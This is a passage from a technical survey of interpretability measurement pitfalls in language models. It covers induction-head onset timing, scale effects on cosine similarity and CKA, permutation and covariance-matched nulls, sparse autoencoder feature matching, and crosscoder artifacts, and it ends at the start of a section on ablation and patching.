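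In Trott's data, larger models had earlier onsets, steeper rises and higher peaks. Part of this could come from taking the highest score across each model's heads, since the largest model has 384 heads and the smallest has 24. Even if individual heads behaved the same way in both models, the maximum of 384 scores would tend to be higher and to pass a given cutoff sooner.

With a fixed cutoff, a steeper rise can also look like an earlier onset, as it did for probe accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues avoid a cutoff by fitting a series of straight lines to the prefix-matching curve and taking the first bend as the onset. By this method, the size of the model had no significant effect on when induction heads appeared, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. What mattered was the number of texts in each training batch, $B$, and their length in tokens, $C$. The number of steps before onset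 was approximately

$$\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

The onsets predicted in this way, converted to tokens, correlated at 0.986 with the observed ones. Training six of the configurations with three random seeds each gave very similar onsets. This doesn't contradict Trott's result, which concerns a different type of head.

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, the formula puts the onset at roughly step 400. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) puts it at around step 1,000, using the average score of the top 2% of heads in seven Pythia models. That study used only eight checkpoints, so it could not date the onset precisely. A researcher who looks for clearly high scores will also find a later date than one who looks for the first bend, which marks the start of the rise. For the two-layer model, the formula gives about step 1,400, far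 earlier than the observed rise from step 8,500. That model has no MLP blocks and a vocabulary a tenth the size of Pythia's, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the timing.

The date also depends on whether the researcher measures attention or the model's predictions. In one of Aoyama and colleagues' models, accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose slightly later than the attention scores. Accuracy counts only the cases where the model ranks the right token first, so it doesn't change when that token moves from last place to second. The right token's average rank does reflect such moves, and it improved at about the same time as the attention scores.

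The choice of cutoff matters most for heads that develop slowly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also tracked *function-vector heads*, which help a model infer a task from examples in the prompt. Their scores began rising at around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training. If such a score rose steadily from 0 to 0.6 over that period, it would reach a cutoff of 0.2 at about step 58,000 and a cutoff of 0.4 at about step 101,000. If an induction score made the same rise between steps 900 and 1,100, it would reach the two cutoffs only 67 steps apart.

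## Similarity and projection measures across layers

Differences in activation scale between layers distort several of the measures described so far. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant doesn't change cosine similarity or centered kernel alignment (CKA), but their scores still may not be comparable across layers. A few large coordinates can determine either score, and the size of those coordinates differs between layers. The score that unrelated activations would get also differs between layers.

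### Two measures that ignore scale

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

CKA compares two whole layers, which may have different numbers of coordinates. The researcher runs the same inputs through both, stores the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and subtracts each column's mean. The linear version is then

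$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains that this is also a cosine. Each layer gives a table of inner products between all pairs of inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a layer's activations doesn't change it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that centering removes any shift common to all inputs, but that CKA remains sensitive to unequal scaling of the coordinates.

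In a small example, two unrelated words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third has the vector (−1, 0), the opposite of the first. Every vector then gains a third coordinate with the same value $s$.

A constant coordinate wouldn't affect CKA, so an example for CKA needs a coordinate that varies. Suppose one layer represents four sentences by a single coordinate with values 1, 1, −1, −1, and another layer represents them by an unrelated coordinate with values 1, −1, 1, −1. Suppose both layers also have a second coordinate, which might reflect punctuation, with values $s$, $-s$, $-s$, $s$.

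| Size $s$ of the added coordinate | Cosine of unrelated words | Cosine of opposite words | CKA of the two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

If the rows were four layers of one model, the words would seem to become more alike with depth, although their relation had not changed. CKA is even more sensitive to the size of a coordinate, because a coordinate three times as large counts 81 times as much. The CKA of 0.988 is correct in that the layers do share the added coordinate, but it would rise only to 1 if they also matched on everything else.

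### Subtracting each layer's average similarity

An early correction comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which measured how much a word's vector depends on its context by averaging the cosine between its vectors in different sentences. In GPT-2, however, even randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. This tendency of vectors to point in similar directions is called *anisotropy*. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of one word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words are on average.

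Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average cosine between random words from that layer's scores. This gives the layers a common zero point but leaves them on different scales, because a layer's adjusted score can't exceed 1 minus its average. Suppose two uses of a word have a cosine of 0.5 before the shared coordinate is added. Their adjusted score is 0.25 when $s$ is 1 and 0.005 when $s$ is 10. Dividing by 1 minus the average would restore 0.5 in both cases.

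The limit matters for Ethayarajh's conclusion that word vectors in GPT-2's last layer are almost maximally specific to their context. The average cosine in that layer was nearly 1, so the adjusted score had to be close to zero regardless of how much the vectors depended on context.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to individual coordinates by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate. In two late layers of XLNet, a language model whose vectors have 768 coordinates, a single coordinate contributed about 99% or more of the average cosine between random tokens. In the last layer, the dominant coordinate had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

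The three coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity were removed and the cosines recalculated. In the input layer of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, the recalculated cosines explained more than 99% of the variance in the original ones. In the last layer, they explained 23%, 21% and 2%, respectively. Cosine similarity therefore reflects nearly the whole vector in the input layer of these models, but mostly a few coordinates in the last layer.

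Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the coordinates that most influenced the cosine were not the ones that most influenced the models' predictions. To correct for this, they standardized each coordinate. Cosines then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, and the apparent decline in the quality of late layers disappeared.

### Four measures of sharing between languages

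Researchers also use similarity measures to check whether a multilingual model represents different languages in the same way. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested four such measures on 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The inputs were 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages.

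- CKA compares a layer's average vectors for the sentences in one language with those for their translations.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) uses the same vectors, but correlates each coordinate with itself across the two languages and averages the absolute values.
- Mixture dominance keeps the principal directions that hold 98% of the variance, fits a normal distribution to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.
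- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at each token's five nearest neighbors and measures how widely they are spread over other languages.

As an external check, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five tasks in English and tested it in the other languages. If a model represents languages in the same way, what it learns in English should transfer to the others. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the models matched their ranking by transfer. OPT is a family of models trained mostly on English.

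| Measure | Rank correlation, all 21 models | Rank correlation without OPT |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mixture dominance | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Transfer also depends on factors such as the amount of training text in each language, and models from the same family resemble each other. Within families, only ILO still had a significant correlation, so ANC's correlation of 0.84 mostly reflects differences between families.

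Unequal variances are a more likely cause of CKA's failure than the direction that all vectors share, to which Holmström and colleagues attribute it. Their CKA subtracts the mean of every coordinate, which removes such a direction. ANC did far better on the same sentence vectors, and it uses correlations, which divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation so that none can outweigh the rest. Unequal variances can't be the whole explanation, because in the OPT and XGLM families the variance was spread over hundreds or thousands of directions.

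Mixture dominance failed more clearly. Its high scores indicated that languages overlapped, but only because the 98% rule had discarded the directions that distinguished them. In every model with a high score, the rule kept just two directions at the highest-scoring layer, out of 1,536 or more in most cases. In such layers, a probe for a token's language was no better than guessing when it used the kept directions, but 96% to 99% accurate when it used the discarded ones.

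CKA also peaked at very different depths, from the input layer in the smallest OPT and XGLM models to the second-to-last layer in SmolLM3-3B and two Qwen3 models. Comparing models at their peak layers would therefore compare different stages of processing. CKA was more useful for comparing languages within one model. Languages with a higher CKA to English tended to have better transfer in 18 of the 21 models, with a median correlation of 0.47.

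Across training checkpoints of BLOOM-1.1B, mixture dominance rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000, which Holmström and colleagues describe as an abrupt phase transition. They had no checkpoint between those two, so the change may have been gradual. The increase may also mark the point at which the variance collapsed into a few directions, although ILO rose over the same period. CKA was already substantial in the middle layers at the earliest checkpoints, even in the smallest BLOOM model, which never developed much sharing by the other measures.

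### Chance levels and shuffled pairs

Another way to put layers on one scale is to measure what each would score by chance. A *null* is the distribution of scores that a measure gives when the effect is absent. For CKA, a researcher can produce a *permutation null* by shuffling the inputs of one layer, so that each sentence's activations in the first layer are paired with a random sentence's activations in the second.

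The result depends on the *participation ratio* (PR), the effective number of dimensions introduced in the discussion of noise tolerance. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1, the ratio is 3.9, although the activations vary in 100 directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA of $n$ randomly paired inputs as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n - 1}.$$

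With 1,001 inputs, the chance level of CKA is 0.02 for two layers with a ratio of 20 and 0.30 for two layers with a ratio of 300. A CKA of 0.30 is therefore strong evidence that the first two layers are related, but no evidence that the second two are. The multilingual comparison did not correct for chance, so a high chance level may have raised its CKA values for OPT and XGLM.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. It recommends a debiased version. Shi and colleagues show that this version averages zero under random pairing for every pair of layers.

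A permutation null doesn't correct for a huge shared coordinate. Shuffling breaks the match in that coordinate too, so the chance level is low while the real score stays near 1. The test shows that the layers have something in common, but not how many coordinates they share.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used permutation nulls to test an influential claim from 2024 that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. They identify two sources of inflation in similarity scores. Wider models tend to have higher similarity by chance. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score rises with depth even for random activations.

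Their correction shuffles the inputs many times, using the same shuffle for all layers, and records the highest score from each shuffle. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of these scores, a score $s$ becomes

$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. With random activations, the corrected scores didn't rise with the number of layers. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best one did not remove the inflation.

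Gröger and colleagues then compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for *neighbor overlap*, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbors that two models have in common. They conclude that models are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in their overall geometry.

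Shi and colleagues object that this correction can create or reverse a trend. The cutoff $\tau$ tends to be set by the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the highest score. In this invented example, the larger model has one pair of layers with a high participation ratio.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA of any pair of layers | 0.30 | 0.36 |
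| Chance level of that pair | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Highest chance level of any pair | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Score corrected by that pair's own chance level | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Score corrected by the highest chance level | 0.22 | 0.15 |

For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign. They consider overall convergence an open question. Fixing the layers removes the need to correct for choosing the best pair, but each pair still needs its own chance level.

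Neighbor overlap avoids much of this difficulty. With $k$ neighbors and $n$ inputs, its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for every pair of layers, or about 0.01 in the test with captioned images. It also depends only on the order of the distances from each input, so it requires less agreement between layers than a measure that uses the sizes of those distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference by giving less credit for a shared neighbor the more its distance differed between the two models. The trend with model size weakened as this rule became stricter.

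Overlap scores are comparable only when they use the same number of inputs, because with more inputs the ten nearest neighbors lie closer and the test depends on finer distinctions between inputs. A coordinate with very large values can also determine which inputs are neighbors.

### Projections and covariance-matched nulls

A projection measure scores how much of a direction lies within a subspace, such as one spanned by three directions that separate moral from neutral text. The score is the length of a unit vector's projection onto the subspace, from 0 to 1. In 4,000 dimensions with equal variance, a random direction would typically score about $\sqrt{3/4000}$, or 0.03, so a score of 0.3 would seem high.

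Activations don't have equal variance in all directions. A *covariance-matched null* accounts for this by drawing random directions with the same covariance as the activations. A random direction then typically scores about $\sqrt{3/\mathrm{PR}}$, which is 0.17 for a participation ratio of 100 and 0.45 for a ratio of 15. At a ratio of 3 it reaches the maximum of 1, so a direction that belongs to the subspace can't score higher than a random one. A low participation ratio therefore raises the chance level of a projection, although it lowers that of CKA.

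In the 2026 methods note cited earlier, Reblitz-Richardson applied such a null to three models. The 95th percentile of the random directions' scores was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a projection of 0.5 would be well above that threshold in OLMo-3 and well below it in Qwen. The thresholds differed because of massive activations, the few huge coordinates described at the start. The coordinate with the most variance held 59% of the total in Qwen, 32% in Llama and 1.4% in OLMo-3.

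The same coordinates gave different directions a high cosine similarity. In Qwen, two directions derived from separate sets of moral and ethical text had a cosine similarity of 0.90, which was below the 95th percentile for random pairs (0.995).

The recommended repair is to standardize each coordinate, as in the discussion of noise tolerance, and then recalculate both the directions and the null. Standardizing can remove real structure. It also gives every coordinate equal weight, including those that barely vary and whose variation may be only noise. A second repair is to remove every coordinate that accounts for more than 5% of the variance.

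In the refusal test mentioned earlier, the two repairs gave opposite results. With standardization, the direction for refusing requests was closer to the moral subspace than the control directions were (0.20 against 0.10). With the large coordinates removed, it was farther away than the controls (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the null is enough in such a case, and that the researcher should measure at another token position or with another prompt format.

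### Token positions with few dimensions

The null can also fail where there is no huge coordinate. Reblitz-Richardson measured projections in the chat version of OLMo-3, at a formatting token just before the model's answer, and as a check left each known moral direction out of the subspace in turn and projected it onto the rest. These directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. Because known moral directions fail this test, a low score for another direction at that token is not evidence that it is unrelated to morality.

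The activations at this token vary in few directions. Their participation ratio was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at tokens in the request. No coordinate held more than 0.2% of the variance, and standardizing lowered the null only to 0.52. Two positions in the same layer can therefore need different nulls, and a test that works at one may be useless at the other.

A low participation ratio suggests that the test may have failed, but doesn't prove it. At the corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio was 9.4, yet known moral directions scored 0.53, above the null of 0.48. The ratio can't exceed the number of inputs minus one, so comparing it between layers or positions requires samples of the same size. Testing directions known to belong to the subspace is more reliable than using any fixed cutoff for the ratio.

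Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing individual directions at such tokens instead. In OLMo-3, the directions for refusing a request and for judging it morally had an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random pairs. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation of the two decisions. But if the random cosines are roughly normally distributed around zero, more than a third of random pairs would also fall below 0.10 in absolute value. The result is therefore evidence only against a strong link between the two directions.

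## Matching sparse features across layers and checkpoints

Researchers measure how strongly a model represents one concept, such as plural nouns, by breaking activations down into *features*, directions that ideally each stand for one concept. They can then compare a feature's strength across layers or checkpoints, but first they have to establish that it is the same feature in each one. A similarity score for two whole layers can't show whether a single concept became stronger between them.

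A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns a set of such directions, called a dictionary, from a layer's activations. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step gives each feature an activation, which the function $\sigma$ sets to zero unless it is large enough. The second step multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, or *decoder vector*) by the feature's activation and adds the results to approximate $x$. Training minimizes the approximation error while penalizing activations, so that only a few features are active at once.

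### Matching separate dictionaries

If a researcher trains a separate SAE for each layer, feature 7 in one layer has no connection with feature 7 in the next, because the order is arbitrary. Researchers usually pair features whose decoder vectors are similar. They can match each feature to its most similar counterpart, so that several may share one, or find the best one-to-one pairing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the two methods produced almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978.

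A more serious problem is that one-to-one matching pairs a feature even when it has no counterpart. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that matching by encoder and matching by decoder can agree on many pairs even when far fewer are strongly aligned. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random initializations also learn partly different features. A poor match between two layers is therefore weak evidence that the layers differ, unless two SAEs trained on the same layer match better.

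*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) uses SAE Match to match features between layers of Gemma 2 2B. The method finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the smallest total squared distance between their weights. For decoder vectors, this is the same as maximizing the sum of the inner products between paired vectors.

In these SAEs, a feature is active only above a learned threshold $\theta$, and both thresholds and activations grow with depth. SAE Match *folds* each threshold into the weights by dividing the feature's activation by $\theta$ and multiplying its decoder vector by $\theta$. The SAE's output stays the same, but every threshold becomes 1, and a feature that had a high threshold now has a long decoder vector.

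An invented example shows how folding can change the pairing. All decoder vectors have length 1 before folding, and the table gives their cosines.

| | Feature B1 (threshold 20) | Feature B2 (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 (threshold 10) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Feature A2 (threshold 1) | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Without folding, the best pairing is A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, whose cosines total 1.70, against 1.45 for A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. Folding multiplies each cosine by both features' thresholds, and the second pairing then has the higher total, 141.5 against 34. For decoder vectors, folding therefore makes features with high thresholds more likely to pair with each other. It doesn't correct for a layer's overall scale, which has no effect on the pairing because doubling every threshold in layer B would double both totals. Balagansky and colleagues matched encoder and decoder weights together,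 where overall scale affects how much each set counts, but decoder weights alone worked about as well.

Folding reduced the matching error, but this is weak evidence because the error was measured on folded weights, and the folded method minimizes that same error. Two other results are more convincing. When features were matched with folding, a language model judged the written descriptions of paired features to be more similar in meaning, and the paired features were active together more often.

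Almost no matched pairs of features had the same meaning before layer 10. This may be due to the SAEs as much as the model. The average number of active features per token was 141 in layer 2, 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4, and when this number varied less between layers, the previous layer's features predicted a layer's activations better. From layer 10 on, matched features stayed similar for about five layers. Chaining the matches between neighboring layers worked over short distances but drifted over longer ones, much as scores do when school tests are linked in a chain.

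In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE for the original model and fine-tune that SAE to follow the changes in the model. This avoids matching separately trained dictionaries.

### One dictionary for several units

A *crosscoder*, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns one dictionary for several layers, checkpoints or models at once. For checkpoints, it works as follows:

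1. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$, collects the activations $a^c(x)$ at each token $x$, and rescales them so that their typical size is the same at every checkpoint.
2. Each checkpoint has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get a single set of feature activations, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,a^c(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
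3. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which reconstructs its activations from the shared features: $\hat{a}^c(x) = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^c_{\text{dec}}$.
4. Training minimizes

$$\sum_c \lVert a^c(x) - \hat{a}^c(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^c \rVert,$$

where $d_i^c$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

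Because $f_i(x)$ is the same at every checkpoint, feature $i$'s contribution can differ between checkpoints only through its decoder vectors. If the feature isn't useful at a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its vector for that checkpoint toward zero. The vector's length, or *decoder norm*, therefore measures the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

Two checkpoints can be said to have the same feature if it is active on the same tokens in both, even if its direction differs. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model, most features' decoder directions drifted substantially between layers, even where their decoder norms stayed high. Matching by decoder similarity could miss such features.

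*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the shape of a feature's norm curve is meaningful but its height is not, because doubling the feature's activations and halving all its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. A researcher can use the ratio of a plural-noun feature's norms to conclude that it doubled in strength during training, but its norms alone can't show whether it is stronger than a verb feature.

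### One feature at three checkpoints

Suppose the plural-noun feature has an activation of 5 on the word "keys". The last two rows show what happens if all the third checkpoint's activations double and the researcher skips the rescaling.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Contribution to the activation vector | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Norm as a share of the maximum | 0.13 | 0.75 | 1 |
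| Decoder norm without rescaling | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Share of the maximum without rescaling | 0.06 | 0.38 | 1 |

The feature grew by a third between checkpoints 2 and 3, but without rescaling it would seem to have nearly tripled. Every other feature's curve would show the same false growth. The squared errors at checkpoint 3 would also count four times as much as before, so training would favor features that are useful at that checkpoint.

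*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this in a comparison of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The chat model had larger activations, which shifted the norm ratios of shared features toward it.

Like dividing a head's output by its layer's average, rescaling also hides any real change that all features share.

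### When features appear in pretraining

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained model, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Pythia's checkpoints near that point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the step at which these features began to form is known only to within about a factor of two.

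In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Pythia's induction heads formed between steps 400 and 1,000, according to the attention-score estimates described earlier. A head's attention pattern and a middle-layer feature with the same label can evidently appear at very different points in training.

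Ge and colleagues tested decoder norm as a measure of a feature's strength by training a probe at each checkpoint to predict whether the feature was active. Across checkpoints, a feature's norm and the probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87, which supports using norms to follow one feature over time. However, the probe's labels came from the crosscoder, so the test can't show that the crosscoder had found the right features.

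Removing features while the model does a task tests whether they causally affect its performance. On tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are", removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features mostly preserved it. The exception was identifying which person in a sentence receives an object, where the top features were necessary but not sufficient.

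He and colleagues applied the method to weights instead of activations. Their dictionaries describe the output matrix at 32 checkpoints in each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. They first centered and rescaled the matrix at each checkpoint so that its overall growth wouldn't affect the norms. In Pythia, the matrix reorganized most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly steps 570 to 1,570. Middle-layer features develop at about the same time, but the timing of the two can differ. In small models trained from scratch, raising only the output matrix's learning rate made the matrix develop earlier, with little effect on the final loss.

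Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time in 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Early features often responded to particular word pieces, such as "-ans", and later ones to classes such as plural nouns for people. They measured a feature's shift from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2 in two ways:

$$\mathrm{RelDec} = \frac{\lVert d^2 \rVert}{\lVert d^1 \rVert + \lVert d^2 \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{RelIE} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^2|}{|\mathrm{IE}^1| + |\mathrm{IE}^2|}.$$

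Here $\mathrm{IE}$ is the feature's indirect effect, a gradient-based estimate of how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then removed the ten most important features for each task, one at a time, and compared the actual effects at the two checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with RelDec and 0.95 with RelIE. In OLMo, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.95. RelIE has an advantage in this test because it estimates the same effect that the test measures. RelDec was usually a fair substitute, but in one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints its correlation was only 0.32.

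### Features that look exclusive to one model

Lindsey and colleagues also compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups by decoder norm: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. The base-only and fine-tuned-only groups each had 4,000 to 5,000 of the million features, but most features in these two groups were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues similarly found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to mix several concepts.

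Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways. They call the first *complete shrinkage*. If a feature contributes $a$ on one token and the crosscoder uses $y$, the loss with a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 1 is $(a - y)^2 + y$, which is lowest at $y = a - 0.5$, or at zero if $a$ is below 0.5. A feature that contributes 4 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets 3.5 and 0, so it looks exclusive to the chat model. The penalty also exaggerates smaller relative differences, turning contributions of 4 and 2 into 3.5 and 1.5.

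In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a base-only and a chat-only feature that are active on the same tokens. If the shared feature has an activation of 5 and a decoder norm of 1 in each model, its penalty is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. The two separate features have the same total penalty, 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10. The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss does not favor the shared feature.

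To find false cases, Minder and colleagues tested how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. For each model $m$, they calculated the multiple $\beta^m$ of the feature's chat contribution that best fits the model's activations $h^m$:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^m(x) \rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

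A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's errors for the base model detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction detects decoupling.

They also replaced the penalty with *BatchTopK*, which weights feature activations by decoder norm and keeps only a fixed number of the largest in each batch. This puts no direct pressure on decoder norms. It also discourages decoupling, because two active features use up more of the limit than one. The table shows how many apparently new features remained in each fine-tuned model, counting a feature as false if $\nu$ exceeded 0.6.

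| Models compared | Apparently new, original penalty | Survived | Apparently new, BatchTopK | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 1,044 | 134 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,232 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 773 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

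Overall, 39% of the apparent differences survived with the original penalty and 94% with BatchTopK. The number of apparent differences depends heavily on the ratio cutoff. In the Gemma base-and-chat crosscoder with the original penalty, 982 features had ratios below 0.6, but only 13 were below 0.2.

A causal test supported these results. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features from each Gemma crosscoder by how specific to the chat model their norms made them appear. They added the chat contributions of either the top or the bottom half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the output with the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, but ranking the same features by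 $\nu$-type ratios identified the important ones.

The pretraining study by Bayazit and colleagues used the original kind of penalty, so some of the features it identified as checkpoint-specific may not be. RelIE can't detect these errors, because a feature whose decoder vector has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint also has no estimated effect there.

### What a shared dictionary assumes

In the factor model, a feature's activation is the construct level and its decoder norm is the loading. Comparing norms requires configural invariance, meaning that the checkpoints have the same features. A crosscoder partly assumes this, because each feature has a single set of activations for all checkpoints. If a feature is active only on words ending in "-s" at first and on all plural nouns later, the crosscoder must either average the two patterns or use two features. Using two features makes it look as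 if one feature disappeared and another emerged. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text.

Ge and colleagues found a case of such splitting. Three features in Pythia-160M all responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during its own part of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, but the total number over training rose with the size of the dictionary. Such cases were rare and mostly involved features that are active often. Their penalty is a sum over checkpoints, so splitting a feature by time does not increase it. Splitting only takes up more space in the dictionary, and a larger dictionary has more room for it. A researcher counting features that emerge late would get a higher count from a larger dictionary,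 even for the same model.

Changing the training loss to favor shared features doesn't remove the assumption. BatchTopK selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. This bias may partly explain why it found no new features after medical training, since 13 features in that crosscoder had ratios below 0.2. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they got more apparently exclusive features but also more decoupling.

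One check is to compare the crosscoder with separate SAEs, which don't have to share features. If the checkpoints had very different features, the separate SAEs should fit much better. Ge and colleagues found that the separate SAEs explained about as much of the variance at each checkpoint as the crosscoder did, with similar numbers of active features, and He and colleagues got a similar result for output matrices. Shared features therefore describe these checkpoints adequately, but other features might too, because SAEs that learn partly different features can fit the same activations about equally well.

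## The effects of ablation and patching at different depths

Ablation and patching seem to avoid the problem of scale because researchers measure their effects at the model's output. Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero. Patching replaces it with the component's output on a chosen other input. If removing one head lowers the logit of the right answer by 2 and removing another lowers it by 1, both effects are in the same unit, whichever layers the heads are in. But each effect also depends on how the rest of the network reacts, and less of the network comes after a deeper component.

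### Direct effects and self-repair

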